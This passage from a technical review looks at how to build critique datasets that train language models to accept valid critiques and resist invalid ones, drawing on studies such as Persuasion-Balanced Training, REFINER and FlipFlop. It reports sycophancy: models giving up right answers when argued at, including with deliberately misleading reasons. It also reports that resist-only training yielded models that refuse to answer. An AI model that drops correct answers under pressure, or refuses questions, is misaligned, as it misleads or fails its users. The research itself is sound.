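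A larger penalty for staying wrong should act like adding records with wrong first answers, so the author should revise more. An experiment by Xu and colleagues fits this comparison only partly. When they raised the penalty from 0 to 0.1, corrections rose from 3.5% to 5.1% of questions. At 0.4, the author abandoned more right answers, as expected, but corrections fell sharply. Perhaps the author learned from the heavier penalty to change its answers without finding better ones.

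### When the response depends on the kind of feedback

ReCrit rewards a correct second answer regardless of the feedback. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (Do, Sonkar and Sachan, 2026) instead trains models to respond differently to different feedback on the same wrong answer. The goal is to train teachers with a simulated student who holds a particular misconception and gives it up only when the teacher addresses it.

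Each simulated student starts with a wrong answer to a mathematics problem and receives one of three kinds of feedback. On the train problem, a student who answered 70 might hear:

- *Targeted*: "The legs lasted different times, so you can't count the two speeds equally."
- *Misaligned*: "You have to include the second leg as well as the first." (This student did include it.)
- *Generic*: "That's not the right answer. Can you try again?"

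The student should switch to 65 only after the targeted feedback. After the other two, it should defend 70, keep it without much comment, or express confusion. This would be bad training for an author, which should recheck and correct 70 after any of the three. The generic feedback is a valid critique, since 70 is wrong.

Untrained models make poor students because they solve the problem as soon as anyone objects. Qwen3-4B moved to the right answer 94% of the time after targeted feedback on one dataset, 93% after misaligned feedback and 92% after generic feedback. Do and colleagues measure selectivity as

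$$\text{SFS}=F_T-\tfrac12(F_M+F_G)$$

where the three terms are the rates of switching to the right answer after targeted, misaligned and generic feedback. Qwen3-4B scored 0.01.

The researchers then built all three forms of training signal for this task. For the written targets, GPT-4o-mini wrote three responses to each piece of feedback, and a second call to the same model discarded any of the wrong kind. This filter removed 14.6% of the responses for Eedi, a set of real multiple-choice questions, but only 0.2% for Malrule, a set of arithmetic problems. Do and colleagues attribute the difference to Eedi's finer categories of misconception. These rates apply to the responses, so they don't indicate how many critiques a builder would have to discard.

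The rejected responses in the preference pairs were the student model's own failures after the first stage of training. In half of them, the student failed to correct its answer properly after targeted feedback. The other half followed misaligned feedback, and in these the student had typically corrected an answer it should have defended. The researchers left out generic feedback because the student already handled it well by then. In the reward, switching to the right answer earned +1 after targeted feedback and −0.5 after misaligned or generic feedback, while not switching earned −1 and +0.5. The smaller values offset the fact that two of the three kinds of feedback call for keeping the answer. With equal numbers of each kind, the average reward is exactly two-thirds of the SFS.

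Training on written targets produced most of the improvement. It raised Qwen3-4B's score by 0.555 on Malrule and 0.250 on Eedi, and Llama-3.1-8B's by 0.447 and 0.090. Preference pairs added little further improvement, and the reward gave more consistent gains.

An author whose answer is correct needs different training targets, but the result is still encouraging for critique sets. Every first answer was wrong, so the student had to use the feedback, not the correctness of its answer, to decide when to revise. But some of the improvement may have been easy to get, because the generic feedback was always the same sentence.

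### Leaving out what the author can't judge

A mixed set may train the author to reject a claim it cannot check. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, argue that such examples can teach a model to respond at random. They trained Google's Flan-PaLM models to judge a claim regardless of the user's opinion of it. In one example, a user with a doctorate in linguistics disagrees that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment, and the model should say that it does.

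Before training, the researchers removed the user's opinion from 100,000 such examples and asked each model about the claim alone. If the model answered incorrectly, they dropped the example from that model's training set. A model that can't judge a claim correctly has no basis for agreeing with the user in one example and disagreeing in the next.

The researchers tested the filter on plainly false sums that the user endorsed, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. A 62-billion-parameter model rejected nearly all of them after training on filtered data, but behaved erratically after training on unfiltered data. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, agreed with every false sum after training on either kind of data. It had judged the original claims barely better than chance, so many of the examples that passed its filter were probably ones it had guessed correctly.

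This is early evidence from models that are now old. Wei and colleagues also didn't test whether the trained models would agree with *correct* sums, so a model that had learned to disagree with everything would have scored perfectly.

To apply the filter to the train problem, the builder would ask the author for the average speed without showing it a critique, and drop the question if the author doesn't answer 65. Asking several times would catch lucky guesses but take more compute. A single pass over the 100,000 examples took the largest Flan-PaLM model nine hours on 192 chips.

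Applied strictly, though, the filter removes the questions on which an author most needs a critic. An author that can't solve the train problem may still confirm that the legs lasted three hours and one hour, and so recognise a valid objection to the answer 70. It makes more sense to filter a critique set by whether the author can check the critic's claims than by whether it can find the answer alone. ReCrit keeps questions that the author gets wrong both times and gives them a small penalty, so training still encourages the author to try.

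Filtering only the records with invalid critiques would keep the useful corrections, but the hardest questions would then appear only with valid critiques. The author could learn the shortcut of accepting the critique whenever a question is hard.

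## How does the share of invalid critiques change what the author learns?

After labelling the critiques and writing a target for each one, a builder still has to decide how many should be invalid. Two ratios describe the mix, and they are easy to confuse. The share of correct first answers determines how often the author should keep its answer, while the share of valid critiques determines how often it should agree with the critic.

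### Right answers and valid critiques

If 75% of the author's first answers are right, and the labels record only whether the critic's verdict is correct, the share of valid critiques depends on the critic.

| Critic | Valid share |
|---|---|
| Objects to every answer | 25% |
| Approves every answer | 75% |
| Objects or approves at random | 50% |
| Objects to 8% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones | 86.5% |

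The last row uses the error rates of the weaker critic in the invented example about collecting sampled critiques. In general, let *q* be the share of first answers that are right, *f* the share of right answers to which the critic objects, and *d* the share of wrong answers to which it objects. The valid share is

$$v = q(1-f) + (1-q)\,d$$

The first term covers the right answers that the critic approves, and the second covers the wrong answers to which it objects.

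When every critique is an objection, *f* and *d* are both 1 and the formula becomes *v* = 1 − *q*. Adding invalid critiques to such a set means adding correct first answers, so an experiment that does this can't show which of the two changed the author's behaviour.

A single figure for the share of valid critiques can also hide a difference between objections and approvals. For the critic in the last row, 90% of approvals are valid, but only 74% of objections are. An author deciding whether to act on an objection needs the 74% figure.

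### What an author can score without reading the reasons

If a share *v* of the critiques is valid, an author that always accepts the critic's verdict is right with probability *v*, and one that always refuses it is right with probability 1 − *v*. Always accepting is therefore right 90% of the time when 90% of critiques are valid, but neither rule does better than chance when half are.

Balancing valid and invalid critiques isn't enough, because the author can ignore them and always keep its first answer. This is the right decision with probability *q*, the share of first answers that are right. If half of the critiques are valid but 90% of the first answers are right, an author that never revises makes the right decision 90% of the time. All of these rules become useless only when half of the critiques are valid and half of the first answers are right.

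A set that contains only objections meets this condition when half of the first answers are right, as in the conversations that Laban and colleagues generated. But the author can't learn to doubt approvals from such a set, because it contains none.

The share of invalid critiques also determines how much practice the author gets at rejecting them. In a set of 10,000 critiques, conceding is a mistake in 1,000 cases if 10% are invalid, and in 5,000 if half are.

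### Why a doubtful critique can deserve different responses

Even an author that checks every critique needs some idea of the valid share, because its checks are fallible. Suppose the author goes through the critic's reasoning and finds a problem in 60% of invalid critiques, but also in 20% of valid ones, because it sometimes misunderstands them. The evidence ratio of such a finding is the second rate divided by the first, 20/60 or 1/3. Bayes' rule then gives the odds that the critique is valid:

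$$\text{odds that the critique is valid} = \text{evidence ratio}\times\frac{v}{1-v}$$

If half of all critiques are valid, the odds that this one is valid are 1/3, a probability of 25%, and the author should reject it. If 90% are valid, the odds are 1/3 × 9 = 3, a probability of 75%, and the author should accept it, even though the text of the critique and the result of the check are the same.

An author trained on equal numbers of valid and invalid critiques can therefore be too suspicious when most critiques are valid. The table shows how often two authors make the right decision with the same invented check.

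| Valid share in use | Rejects critiques in which it finds a problem | Accepts every critique |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 50% |
| 90% | 78% | 90% |

When 90% of critiques are valid, the author that checks them does worse than the one that doesn't. Of every 1,000 critiques, it correctly rejects 60 invalid ones but wrongly rejects 180 valid ones. This over-resistance comes from the mix of critiques rather than from an inability to tell valid ones from invalid ones.

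The share of invalid critiques matters less when the author has a better check. Suppose the author finds problems in 60% of invalid critiques but only 3% of valid ones. Finding a problem then multiplies the odds that a critique is valid by 1/20. Even where 90% of critiques are valid, those odds fall from 9 to 9/20, a probability of about 31%, so rejecting the critique is still right.

The author also has to use the share for the type of critique being judged. For example, if the author applies the weaker of the two checks to an objection from the critic in the earlier table and finds a problem, the calculated chance that the objection is valid is 68% using the overall valid share of 86.5%, but 49% using the valid share for objections alone.

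So far the two possible mistakes have counted equally. If giving up a right answer has penalty *C* and leaving a wrong one in place has penalty *B*, the author should accept a critique when the odds that it is valid exceed *C*/*B*. If *C* is five times *B*, the author needs to be at least 83% sure that the critique is valid, and should reject the doubtful critique even where 90% of critiques are valid. Reward weights have the same effect, and ReCrit's weights put the threshold at about 59%.

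This assumes that an author that accepts a valid objection then finds the right answer. If it does so only half the time, accepting a valid objection is worth half as much, and the odds that an objection is valid have to be twice as high to justify accepting it.

### Training on only valid, only invalid or mixed challenges

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) introduced Persuasion-Balanced Training, which uses two kinds of preference pair, in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*. They compared it with training a model only to accept challenges or only to resist them.

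The data come from discussions of trivia questions between two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model first answers alone, because the second model would otherwise tend to adopt the first one's answer. The models then take turns as persuader and listener. A persuader writes one reply that appeals to logic, one that appeals to emotion and one that stresses the persuader's credibility. A listener writes one reply when instructed to defer to the other model and another when instructed never to change its answer. Each reply starts a new branch of the conversation, and a branch ends when the models agree or after four turns in total.

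The persuader is told that its own answer is right and the other model's is wrong, regardless of which is correct. A challenge is valid if the persuader's answer is right. Valid and invalid challenges therefore come from the same prompts, a precaution that Khan and colleagues also recommend for debates.

The branches form a tree, and each reply *y* in it gets a score:

$$s(y)=\text{correct}(y)+\sum_{y'\in c(y)} s(y')$$

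Here correct(*y*) is 1 if the reply *y* gives the right answer and 0 otherwise, and *c*(*y*) is the set of replies that directly follow *y*. A reply can therefore get points by leading to right answers later.

Suppose the author has answered 65 km/h to the train problem and the other model argues for 70. The reply "I'm staying with 65" earns one point, and its score rises to 3 if two later replies also give 65. The reply "You're right, it's 70" earns nothing, and its branch ends because the models now agree. The two replies form a preference pair, from which the author should learn to prefer the first.

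Taken literally, the formula can also favour the wrong reply. If the model has answered 70 and the other model correctly argues for 65, accepting earns one point and ends the branch. Refusing earns nothing by itself, but it gives the other model more chances to repeat 65, and each repetition adds a point. Without an adjustment for length, some pairs could rank refusing a valid correction above accepting it.

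Stengel-Eskin and colleagues kept only pairs whose two replies gave different answers, and built three training sets from them. The accept-only set trained the model to give up wrong answers, and the resist-only set trained it to keep right ones. The balanced set had equal numbers of both kinds of example, so they discarded some of the more common resistance examples. The accept-only set was the smallest, so they limited the others to its size. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred replies and then applied DPO to the pairs.

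Valid critiques make up 100%, 0% and 50% of these sets, respectively. But every critique disputes the author's first answer, so the share of correct first answers also differs, at 0%, 100% and 50%. The results show the combined effect of both shares.

One test measured how often an adversary could argue a model into a false answer over several rounds.

| Training | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
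|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0% | 54.4% | 60.8% |
| Accept-only | 68.5% | 57.5% | 85.8% |
| Resist-only | 17.1% | 29.9% | 15.1% |
| Balanced | 41.8% | 38.4% | 22.7% |

Resist-only training should score best on this test, since a model that rejected every challenge would get a perfect score. On the 70B model, it beat balanced training by 7.6 percentage points, but the standard deviation across the three resist-only runs was 13.6 points. Balanced training barely helped Mistral, and on one of the four groups of questions it made Mistral easier to mislead (55.2%, up from 31.1%).

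A second test used equal numbers of valid and invalid challenges. In each cell below, the first figure is the model's accuracy when an invalid challenge disputes a right answer, and the second is its accuracy when a valid challenge disputes a wrong answer.

| Training | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3% / 65.6% | 27.1% / 59.2% | 54.5% / 61.5% |
| Accept-only | 20.9% / 62.6% | 27.6% / 57.4% | 41.7% / 66.2% |
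| Resist-only | 64.7% / 22.4% | 54.7% / 19.4% | 50.7% / 13.7% |
| Balanced | 53.0% / 59.2% | 61.7% / 60.2% | 80.4% / 68.7% |

A model that always accepted or always refused would average 50% on this test. All three models with balanced training scored higher, averaging 56.1%, 61.0% and 74.6%. Five of the six models with one-sided training scored below 50%.

After balanced training, the 70B model got better at both resisting invalid challenges and accepting valid ones, so it had not just become less willing to change its mind.

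One-sided training had effects beyond making models stubborn or compliant. After resist-only training, the 70B model gave the right answer slightly less often than before when it faced an invalid challenge. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that some of these runs produced a model that refuses to answer questions and so can't earn any points. Accept-only training changed the smaller models little, perhaps because they already accepted most invalid challenges.

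The researchers also replied to answers with "I don't think so. Are you sure?" and then asked for a final answer. The untrained 70B model's accuracy fell from 73.1% to 40.1%. With balanced training, accuracy was 73.2% before the challenge and 73.4% after. With resist-only training, it was 43.9% before and 43.5% after, so the model rarely changed its answers, but fewer of them were correct to begin with.

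Surprisingly, accept-only training also reduced the drop to 9.5 points. This may be because the bare challenge contains no alternative answer for the model to accept.

Balanced training lowered the 8B model's accuracy before the challenge from 61.6% to 54.7%, but raised its accuracy after the challenge from 34.4% to 52.4%.

### What the balanced model relies on

To find out what made the balanced model change its answer, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tried to predict when the 8B version would switch. Their predictions were 96.4% accurate, and still 95.9% accurate when based only on the probabilities that the model assigned to its own answer and to the alternative. How confident each side sounded had no significant effect.

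In Bayes' rule terms, the model's evidence is how plausible it finds the two answers. Judging by plausibility works well for trivia, where recognising the right name is often easier than recalling it. An author could do the same with the train problem, switching to 65 because it seems more likely than 70, without following the argument about how long the legs lasted. The analysis didn't measure argument quality, so we can't tell whether better arguments had any additional effect.

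### Working with a weaker model

In ordinary use, challenges may not be evenly split between valid and invalid. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tested this by having a 70B model and an untrained 8B model agree on answers to trivia questions. The larger model knows more, so most of the challenges it receives should be invalid.

Both models answer independently, and then one is the first to read the other's answer and respond to it. For untrained models, the result depended on which model responded first. When the 70B model did, it often deferred to the weaker model, and the team's accuracy was 8.7 points lower than in the opposite order. After balanced training, the 70B model lost only 2.1 points from its solo accuracy when it responded first, and average team accuracy rose from 71.7% to about 74%. Resist-only training made the 70B model worse than its partner.

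The pattern was similar on yes-or-no questions that require several steps of everyday reasoning. The untrained team scored 78.5% in the better order and 73.2% in the worse one, while the team with a balanced model scored 78.5% and 77.7%. Training removed most of the gap between the two orders but didn't improve on the best untrained result.

This suggests that an author trained on an even mix can handle a different mix, at least on trivia and similar questions. But the study tested only three shares of valid critiques, so we don't know whether 30% or 70% would have worked as well as 50%.

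### Replacing feedback with random feedback

In *REFINER*, Paul, Ismayilzada and colleagues (2023) varied the share of bad feedback in smaller steps. They trained models with 220 or 770 million parameters to write the equation for a math word problem and revise it after feedback. The feedback follows templates that give the type and place of an error, for example that the operator in the first equation is wrong. During training, it normally comes from an oracle with access to the correct equation.

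In one experiment, researchers imitated an unreliable critic by replacing the oracle's feedback with random feedback some of the time, and trained a separate model at each noise level. The training target was always the correct equation. The feedback had no labels showing whether it was random, so the model could learn which feedback to trust only from how useful it was.

This experiment changes the critiques without directly changing the first answers, so it isolates the effect of the share of valid critiques better than Persuasion-Balanced Training does. That share is roughly one minus the noise level, or slightly more because random feedback is sometimes true by chance.

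Models trained with less than 50% noise did about as well as the one trained without noise. Above 75%, it no longer mattered whether feedback came from the oracle or from an imperfect trained critic, and Paul and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to ignore its critic.

That is a large loss, because good feedback helped a lot in the main experiments. The smaller model wrote 66.0% of the equations correctly with the oracle, 47.2% with the trained critic and 39.8% with no critic in use.

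A model trained with nearly half of its feedback random didn't do measurably worse, even though the Bayes calculation suggests it might rely less on the oracle later. One possible reason is that this feedback only points to where an error might be. Checking a place that has no error takes little work, so the model can follow every hint.

Training on correct feedback and then using noisy feedback did more harm than the reverse. When Paul and colleagues trained the model with the oracle and added noise only in use, 25% noise was enough to make the results worse than with the trained critic. More than 50% noise significantly harmed the model, which had learned to rely on feedback that was always right.

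In a separate check of 500 cases, the smaller version of the trained critic gave exactly the expected feedback only 69.5% of the time. It seems to have erred at least as often as the oracle with 25% noise but done less damage. Its mistakes may have been milder, since partly correct feedback was also counted as wrong.

The noise experiment used random template feedback, which is invalid but not persuasive and contains no arguments for a wrong answer. Its models are also far smaller and older than the ones people now ask to revise their work.

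### Changing the answers instead of the critiques

Two later studies found that a half-and-half mix works best, but they varied the share of right first answers.

*Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement* (Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses a stronger teacher model to train a student model. The student answers a question, and the teacher criticises the answer and writes a better one. The student then learns to produce the better answer from the question, its first answer and the critique. After training, the student gets only the question.

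They trained five versions of Llama-3.1-8B, each on 25,000 examples with a different share of correct student answers. Average accuracy across their benchmarks was 38.6% when all the student answers were correct, 39.9% when half were, and 36.8% when none were. They argue that a mixed set teaches the model to judge whether a critique is valid.

The experiment doesn't support that conclusion. The teacher was trying to be accurate in all five sets, so accepting every critique would have been a good rule in each. The sets differ in whether the critiques mostly approve or mostly object. The researchers also sorted the student answers by the teacher's verdict instead of an answer key. A right answer that the teacher rejected therefore counted as wrong, and there is no record of how many critiques were invalid.

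The result suggests that practice at both confirming and repairing answers is better than practice at only one. The advantage over a set with only right answers is 1.3 percentage points.

In *DICE*, Li, Liao and colleagues (2025) studied a similar ratio in training sets without critiques. They trained a small model (1.5 billion parameters) to rewrite a larger model's answer in a required format and correct it where necessary. Each training set contained 5,000 examples from MATH, a collection of competition problems. The table shows the accuracy of the rewritten answers for each of four larger models.

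| Larger model in use | 100% right in training | 75% right | 50% right | 25% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 67.8% | 68.8% | 70.8% | 65.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 79.0% | 79.4% | 78.0% | 74.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.8% | 70.6% | 72.0% | 67.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 33.6% | 33.0% | 34.4% | 34.0% |
| Average | 63.1% | 63.0% | 63.8% | 60.5% |

Li and colleagues prefer the 50% mix. But with 500 test questions, one percentage point is only five questions, so the differences between the first three columns could easily be chance. The drop at 25% is more convincing, though Llama 3 8B doesn't show it.

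They attribute the results to what the small model practises. It learns to copy the first answers when most of them are right, which suits a strong partner, and to correct them when more are wrong, which suits a weak one. They suspect that at 25% the small model sees more errors than it can fix.

The table loosely fits this account. The 75% mix did best with the strongest partner, and the 50% mix did best with Llama 3 8B, which ends up with only about a third of its answers right. As with the valid share, matching the training mix to the conditions of use may help.

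### Keeping the answers and changing the critiques

Kapusuzoglu and colleagues came closer to testing critique validity in a smaller experiment on about 10,000 problems. They kept the student answers and target answers the same and changed only the critiques. One version of the training set used the original critiques, which identified the student's error. Another used critiques written for answers to unrelated problems. A third used the same sentence every time, which said that the answer was incorrect and asked for a correction.

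| Critiques in training | MATH-500 | AMC23 | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific and relevant | 55.5% | 31.7% | 12.2% |
| The same general sentence | 54.0% | 26.7% | 7.8% |
| Specific but about another problem | 53.3% | 18.3% | 6.7% |

The three benchmarks contain competition mathematics, and the figures are averages over three training runs. Irrelevant critiques led to lower scores than a sentence with no detail. Cen and colleagues likewise found that false details were worse than missing ones. The gap is clearest on AMC23. On AIME24, which has 30 problems, even the best and worst versions differ by less than two problems. On GSM8K, an easier set of school problems, the three versions scored within 0.2 points of each other.

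The relevant and irrelevant versions use the same first answers and roughly correspond to valid shares near 100% and near 0%. But no version tests a share in between, and the irrelevant critiques are easy to recognise because they are extreme cases of re-pairing.

This experiment also measured how well the student solves problems by itself, since it receives no critiques when it is used. Bad critiques made its training less useful. An author that is learning when to refuse advice might benefit from the same critiques, because recognising bad ones is part of its task.

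In another test, Kapusuzoglu and colleagues did give the trained student a critique. They asked for the smallest positive integer divisible by five distinct primes, which is 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 = 2310. Both the trained and the untrained model answered correctly when the critique was sensible, but only the trained model did when it was nonsensical, such as advice about the quadratic formula.

Kapusuzoglu and colleagues describe similar cases in algebra and geometry but report detailed results only for this problem. Those results show that a model can ignore an irrelevant critique without having trained on deliberately invalid ones, but the model might still accept a plausible mistake, such as the claim that 1 is a prime and the answer is therefore 1 × 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210. The researchers leave a systematic study of adversarial critiques to future work.

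### Choosing a share

None of these experiments varied the share of valid critiques in small steps for a current model that receives critiques when deployed. The best share is therefore unknown, and it probably depends on the task and on how well the author can check a critique.

Equal numbers of valid and invalid objections are a reasonable starting point. This mix makes accepting every objection as useless as rejecting every one, and Persuasion-Balanced Training worked much better with both kinds than with only one. Moderate noise did little harm to the models that Paul and colleagues trained, so the exact ratio may not matter much. Extreme ratios are riskier, because those models ignored the critic when most feedback was random and relied on it too much when none of it was random.

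A builder who expects mostly valid critiques in use can still train on an even mix, since it gives the author more practice at recognising invalid ones. The author may then need a different threshold for accepting critiques. In the earlier example, raising the valid share from 50% to 90% multiplies the odds that a critique is valid by nine. A short final stage of training on the expected mix might teach the author this adjustment, though none of these studies tested it.

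Balancing the whole set isn't enough if the share of invalid critiques differs between parts of it. Suppose half of the questions are hard and half are easy, with 90% of the critiques valid on the hard ones and 10% on the easy ones. The overall share is 50%, but an author can make the right decision 90% of the time by accepting every critique on the hard questions and refusing the rest. Filtering out invalid critiques that the author can't check would push a set toward this imbalance. The builder therefore has to compare the shares within each level of difficulty, within each subject and for each critic.

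## How realistic do the invalid critiques have to be?

Invalid critiques that don't resemble real ones can make a training set fail, even if it includes a sensible share of them at every level of difficulty. They may differ from the valid critiques in style, so the model being trained learns a shortcut, such as judging critiques by their length, rudeness or vagueness. They may also contain mistakes that real critics don't make, so the model learns to catch those but still accepts critiques with realistic mistakes.

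### When style predicts the label

Suppose a set has 500 valid and 500 invalid critiques, and the invalid ones tend to be longer.

| | Long | Short |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid | 350 | 150 |
| Valid | 150 | 350 |

An author that rejects every long critique and accepts every short one decides correctly 700 times in 1,000 without evaluating any of the arguments. If length is unrelated to validity in deployment, the same rule does no better than chance.

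The builder can remove this cue by keeping equal numbers of long and short critiques under each label. Here that leaves 150 critiques in each of the four groups, or 600 in all, and discards 40% of the set. Shortening the long critiques keeps the whole set, but the rewriting may leave traces of its own. If one model rewrites all the critiques, both valid and invalid, those traces are less likely to predict the label.

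The same approach applies to tone, which is why Xu and colleagues mix opposing, neutral and supportive feedback in ReCrit. However, they didn't test whether the mix helps. Their ablations change the reward, its weights, the step that picks the final answer and the scheduling of training, but not the mix of tones, so there is no comparison with, for example, a version trained only on opposing feedback.

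ReCrit's feedback contains no facts about the question, so once the tone is uninformative, the model can only recheck its own work. When critiques include reasons, a model that can't rely on tone can still examine those reasons, so mixing tones may be more useful there than in ReCrit.

### Planted errors and natural ones

Planted mistakes can still be unrealistic after the shortcut cues are removed. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models that learn to correct planted errors can also correct natural ones. The experiments used three small models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, to multiply four-digit numbers and solve 4×4 Sudoku puzzles.

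Each model had two versions for each task, one trained only on correct worked solutions and the other on a mix in which 80% of the solutions were correct and 20% contained one to four planted errors. Each error appeared as a wrong step, such as 9872 + 86380 = 106252, followed by "Ah! I made a mistake" and then the correct step with 96252. The loss excluded the wrong step, so the model learned to notice and repair the error but not to make it.

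The researchers based their planted errors on the mistakes that models made after training on correct multiplications. Their program adds or drops a carry, changes a digit or two, or shifts the result by a small amount. To check that the planted errors were realistic, they collected 100 solutions with natural errors from each model and generated 10,000 planted errors for each solution. For 95% to 99% of the natural errors, at least one planted error matched exactly.

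Even so, training on planted errors raised accuracy on multiplication by less than five percentage points for every model. On Sudoku, it raised the accuracy of two models by about ten points and had no effect on the third.

To find out why, Wu and colleagues gave the trained models unfinished solutions that ended in an error and checked whether the next step acknowledged the error. Some of the errors came from the planting program, and the others were natural errors by the version of the same model trained only on correct solutions.

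| Model and task | Noticed planted errors | Noticed natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| Gemma 3 1B, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |

Qwen's multiplication result is the best of these, but the model corrected only 40% of the natural errors, compared with 99% of the planted ones. It often wrote that it had made a mistake and then repeated the same wrong step.

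The models may have missed natural errors in multiplication because checking a step is about as hard as doing it. Wu and colleagues therefore added Sudoku, where it is easy to check whether a move breaks a rule, but the models still missed natural errors. They conclude that planted errors have to match the model's own errors in context, not just in kind.

A model would catch planted errors more easily than natural ones if it checked each step against what it would have written. A planted error can fall on a sum the model would get right, so the comparison would reveal it. A natural error occurs where the model's own calculation goes wrong, so the comparison would find nothing. Wu and colleagues didn't establish how the models detect errors, but they suggest that a model that repeats its wrong step still assigns that step the highest probability.

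They also suggest that reinforcement learning works better because it trains a model on its own errors. They didn't train a model that way, so the experiment doesn't test this part of the argument.

### How far the result applies to critiques

Wu and colleagues planted errors in a model's own reasoning rather than in critiques, and the model had to detect them without any hint that they were there. A model that receives an invalid critique of its answer is told which claim to examine, and the mistake is somebody else's. Both differences should make its task easier. Wu and colleagues' models were also small and the tasks artificial, so we shouldn't expect drops of the same size in a critique set.

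An invalid critique is hardest to reject when the author and the critic are prone to the same mistake. Suppose a critic objects to an answer of 65 km/h for an average speed because "the average of two speeds lies halfway between them". An author that would never average the speeds can reject this easily and learns little from doing so. If the author is tempted to average them, it may repeat the critic's mistake when it checks the objection and conclude that the critic is right, so it needs the training example much more. How realistic an invalid critique is therefore depends partly on the author, and a set that is hard for one model may be trivial for another.

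Natural mistakes are also harder to imitate in critiques than in arithmetic. Wu and colleagues could cover nearly all natural multiplication errors with six types of planted error, but nobody can write such a list for objections to a program or a scientific argument. When Wu's team asked language models to plant more realistic errors, the models often labeled the errors as mistakes or produced ones that looked unnatural. Khan and colleagues had similar trouble with critics assigned to defend wrong answers.

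The Sudoku experiment also suggests that blatant mistakes aren't enough. When Wu and colleagues planted only invalid moves, such as ones that broke a rule of the puzzle, the models didn't learn to correct errors. They had to add moves that were legal but not yet justified by the position on the board. The equivalent in a critique is a claim that sounds reasonable but doesn't follow from the problem, such as the midpoint argument. An arithmetic error in a critique, such as 180 divided by 3 is 12, would be more like an illegal move.

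### More wordings or more tasks

Rephrasing the critiques in a training set is an easy way to make it look more varied. Laban and colleagues tested the effect when they fine-tuned Mistral 7B on their FlipFlop conversations, in half of which the model should change its answer. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell between the model's first and final answers.

| Training data | Drop on all tests | Drop on the hardest tests |
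|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 26.5 |
| One task, one wording | 17.3 | 27.5 |
| One task, 40 wordings | 19.4 | 35.1 |
| Three tasks, 40 wordings | 5.7 | 12.1 |
| Three tasks, 40 wordings, plus general instructions | 3.8 | 12.9 |
| The same, with conversations selected by Mistral's answers | 6.1 | 15.0 |

The hardest tests combine three tasks and three challenges that Laban and colleagues kept out of the training data. The tasks involve science questions, legal questions and checking summaries. In one challenge the user claims a doctorate in linguistics, in another the user says a teacher called the answer wrong, and in the third the user says, "I don't think so, are you sure?"

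Training on only one task made the overall drop worse, and going from one wording to 40 didn't help. Training on three tasks with the same 40 wordings made the drop smaller than it was before training, even on the hardest tests. The results on the hardest tests are better evidence because the full set of tests includes one of the three training tasks, spotting logical fallacies.

Training changed the style of the responses much more reliably than the decisions. Before training, Mistral apologised in 61% of the conversations. All five trained versions apologised in less than 2%, including the two whose accuracy fell further than it had before training.

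Each row of results comes from a single training run, and Laban and colleagues compared only two task counts, one and three. They also point out that a model that never changes its answer would show no drop, so a smaller drop may partly reflect a general tendency to keep answers. The main lesson for a critique set is probably that paraphrasing can't replace new content, since 40 rewordings of the midpoint argument still contain only one mistake.

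### Disagreement with and without reasons

The FlipFlop challenges give no reasons, and neither does most of the feedback in studies of sycophancy. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, compared disagreement with and without reasons. They gave a model a multiple-choice question, told it that it had previously chosen the right answer, and showed it a wrong answer from one other model. They presented the wrong answer in four ways, which would look like this for the train problem:

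- *Bare answer*: "70."
- *Assertion*: "The correct answer is 70."
- *Generic text*: "70 fits the overall direction of the question, and nothing clearly rules it out."
- *Specific false reasons*: "The train ran at 60 and then at 80, and the average of those is 70."

The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong answer in 500 cases.

| How the wrong answer appears | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
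|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| Assertion | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| Generic text | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| Specific false reasons | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

GPT-4o's rates are much higher than they would be in ordinary use because Hao and colleagues chose cases in which it seemed easy to mislead. In 193 of the 500 cases, contrary to the prompt, GPT-4o had originally picked the same wrong answer that the other model now defended. Comparing the rows within a column is therefore safer than comparing the models.

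Specific false reasons misled every model more often than generic text did, by 9 percentage points for GPT-4o, 25 for DeepSeek and 18 for Qwen. The specific reasons were also about 100 tokens longer, so length may explain some of the difference. Length can't explain all of it for DeepSeek, which adopted the wrong answer 12 points less often with the generic text than with the assertion, even though the generic text was about 130 tokens longer.

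Training only on bare disagreement therefore leaves out the more misleading kind of critique. Adding generic text to the disagreement may not help either, because DeepSeek already seems to treat such text as a bad sign, and a training set full of it would reward the model for something it does anyway.

The same study also has evidence about reasoning that was not written to mislead. Five copies of GPT-4o answered exam questions. When they disagreed on a question, each copy answered it again under several conditions. In 487 cases, a copy kept its answer when it reconsidered on its own and when it saw only the other copies' answers, but switched to one of those answers when it also saw their reasoning. It went from wrong to right in 146 of these cases, from right to wrong in 166, and from one wrong answer to another in 175.

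These arguments are similar to sampled critiques, and they misled GPT-4o about as often as they corrected it. Copies of the same model are also likely to miss the same errors. A builder who wants invalid critiques that a particular model is likely to accept could therefore start with critiques sampled from that model.

### Keeping the critiques that work

Another way to find tempting critiques is to try them before training on the model that wrote the answers, and keep the invalid ones that cause a false reversal. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, trained models on cases chosen in a similar way. They asked six models yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, medicine and hate speech, then sent each model up to four messages that argued for the wrong answer. They collected 9,497 cases in which a model gave up an initially right answer.

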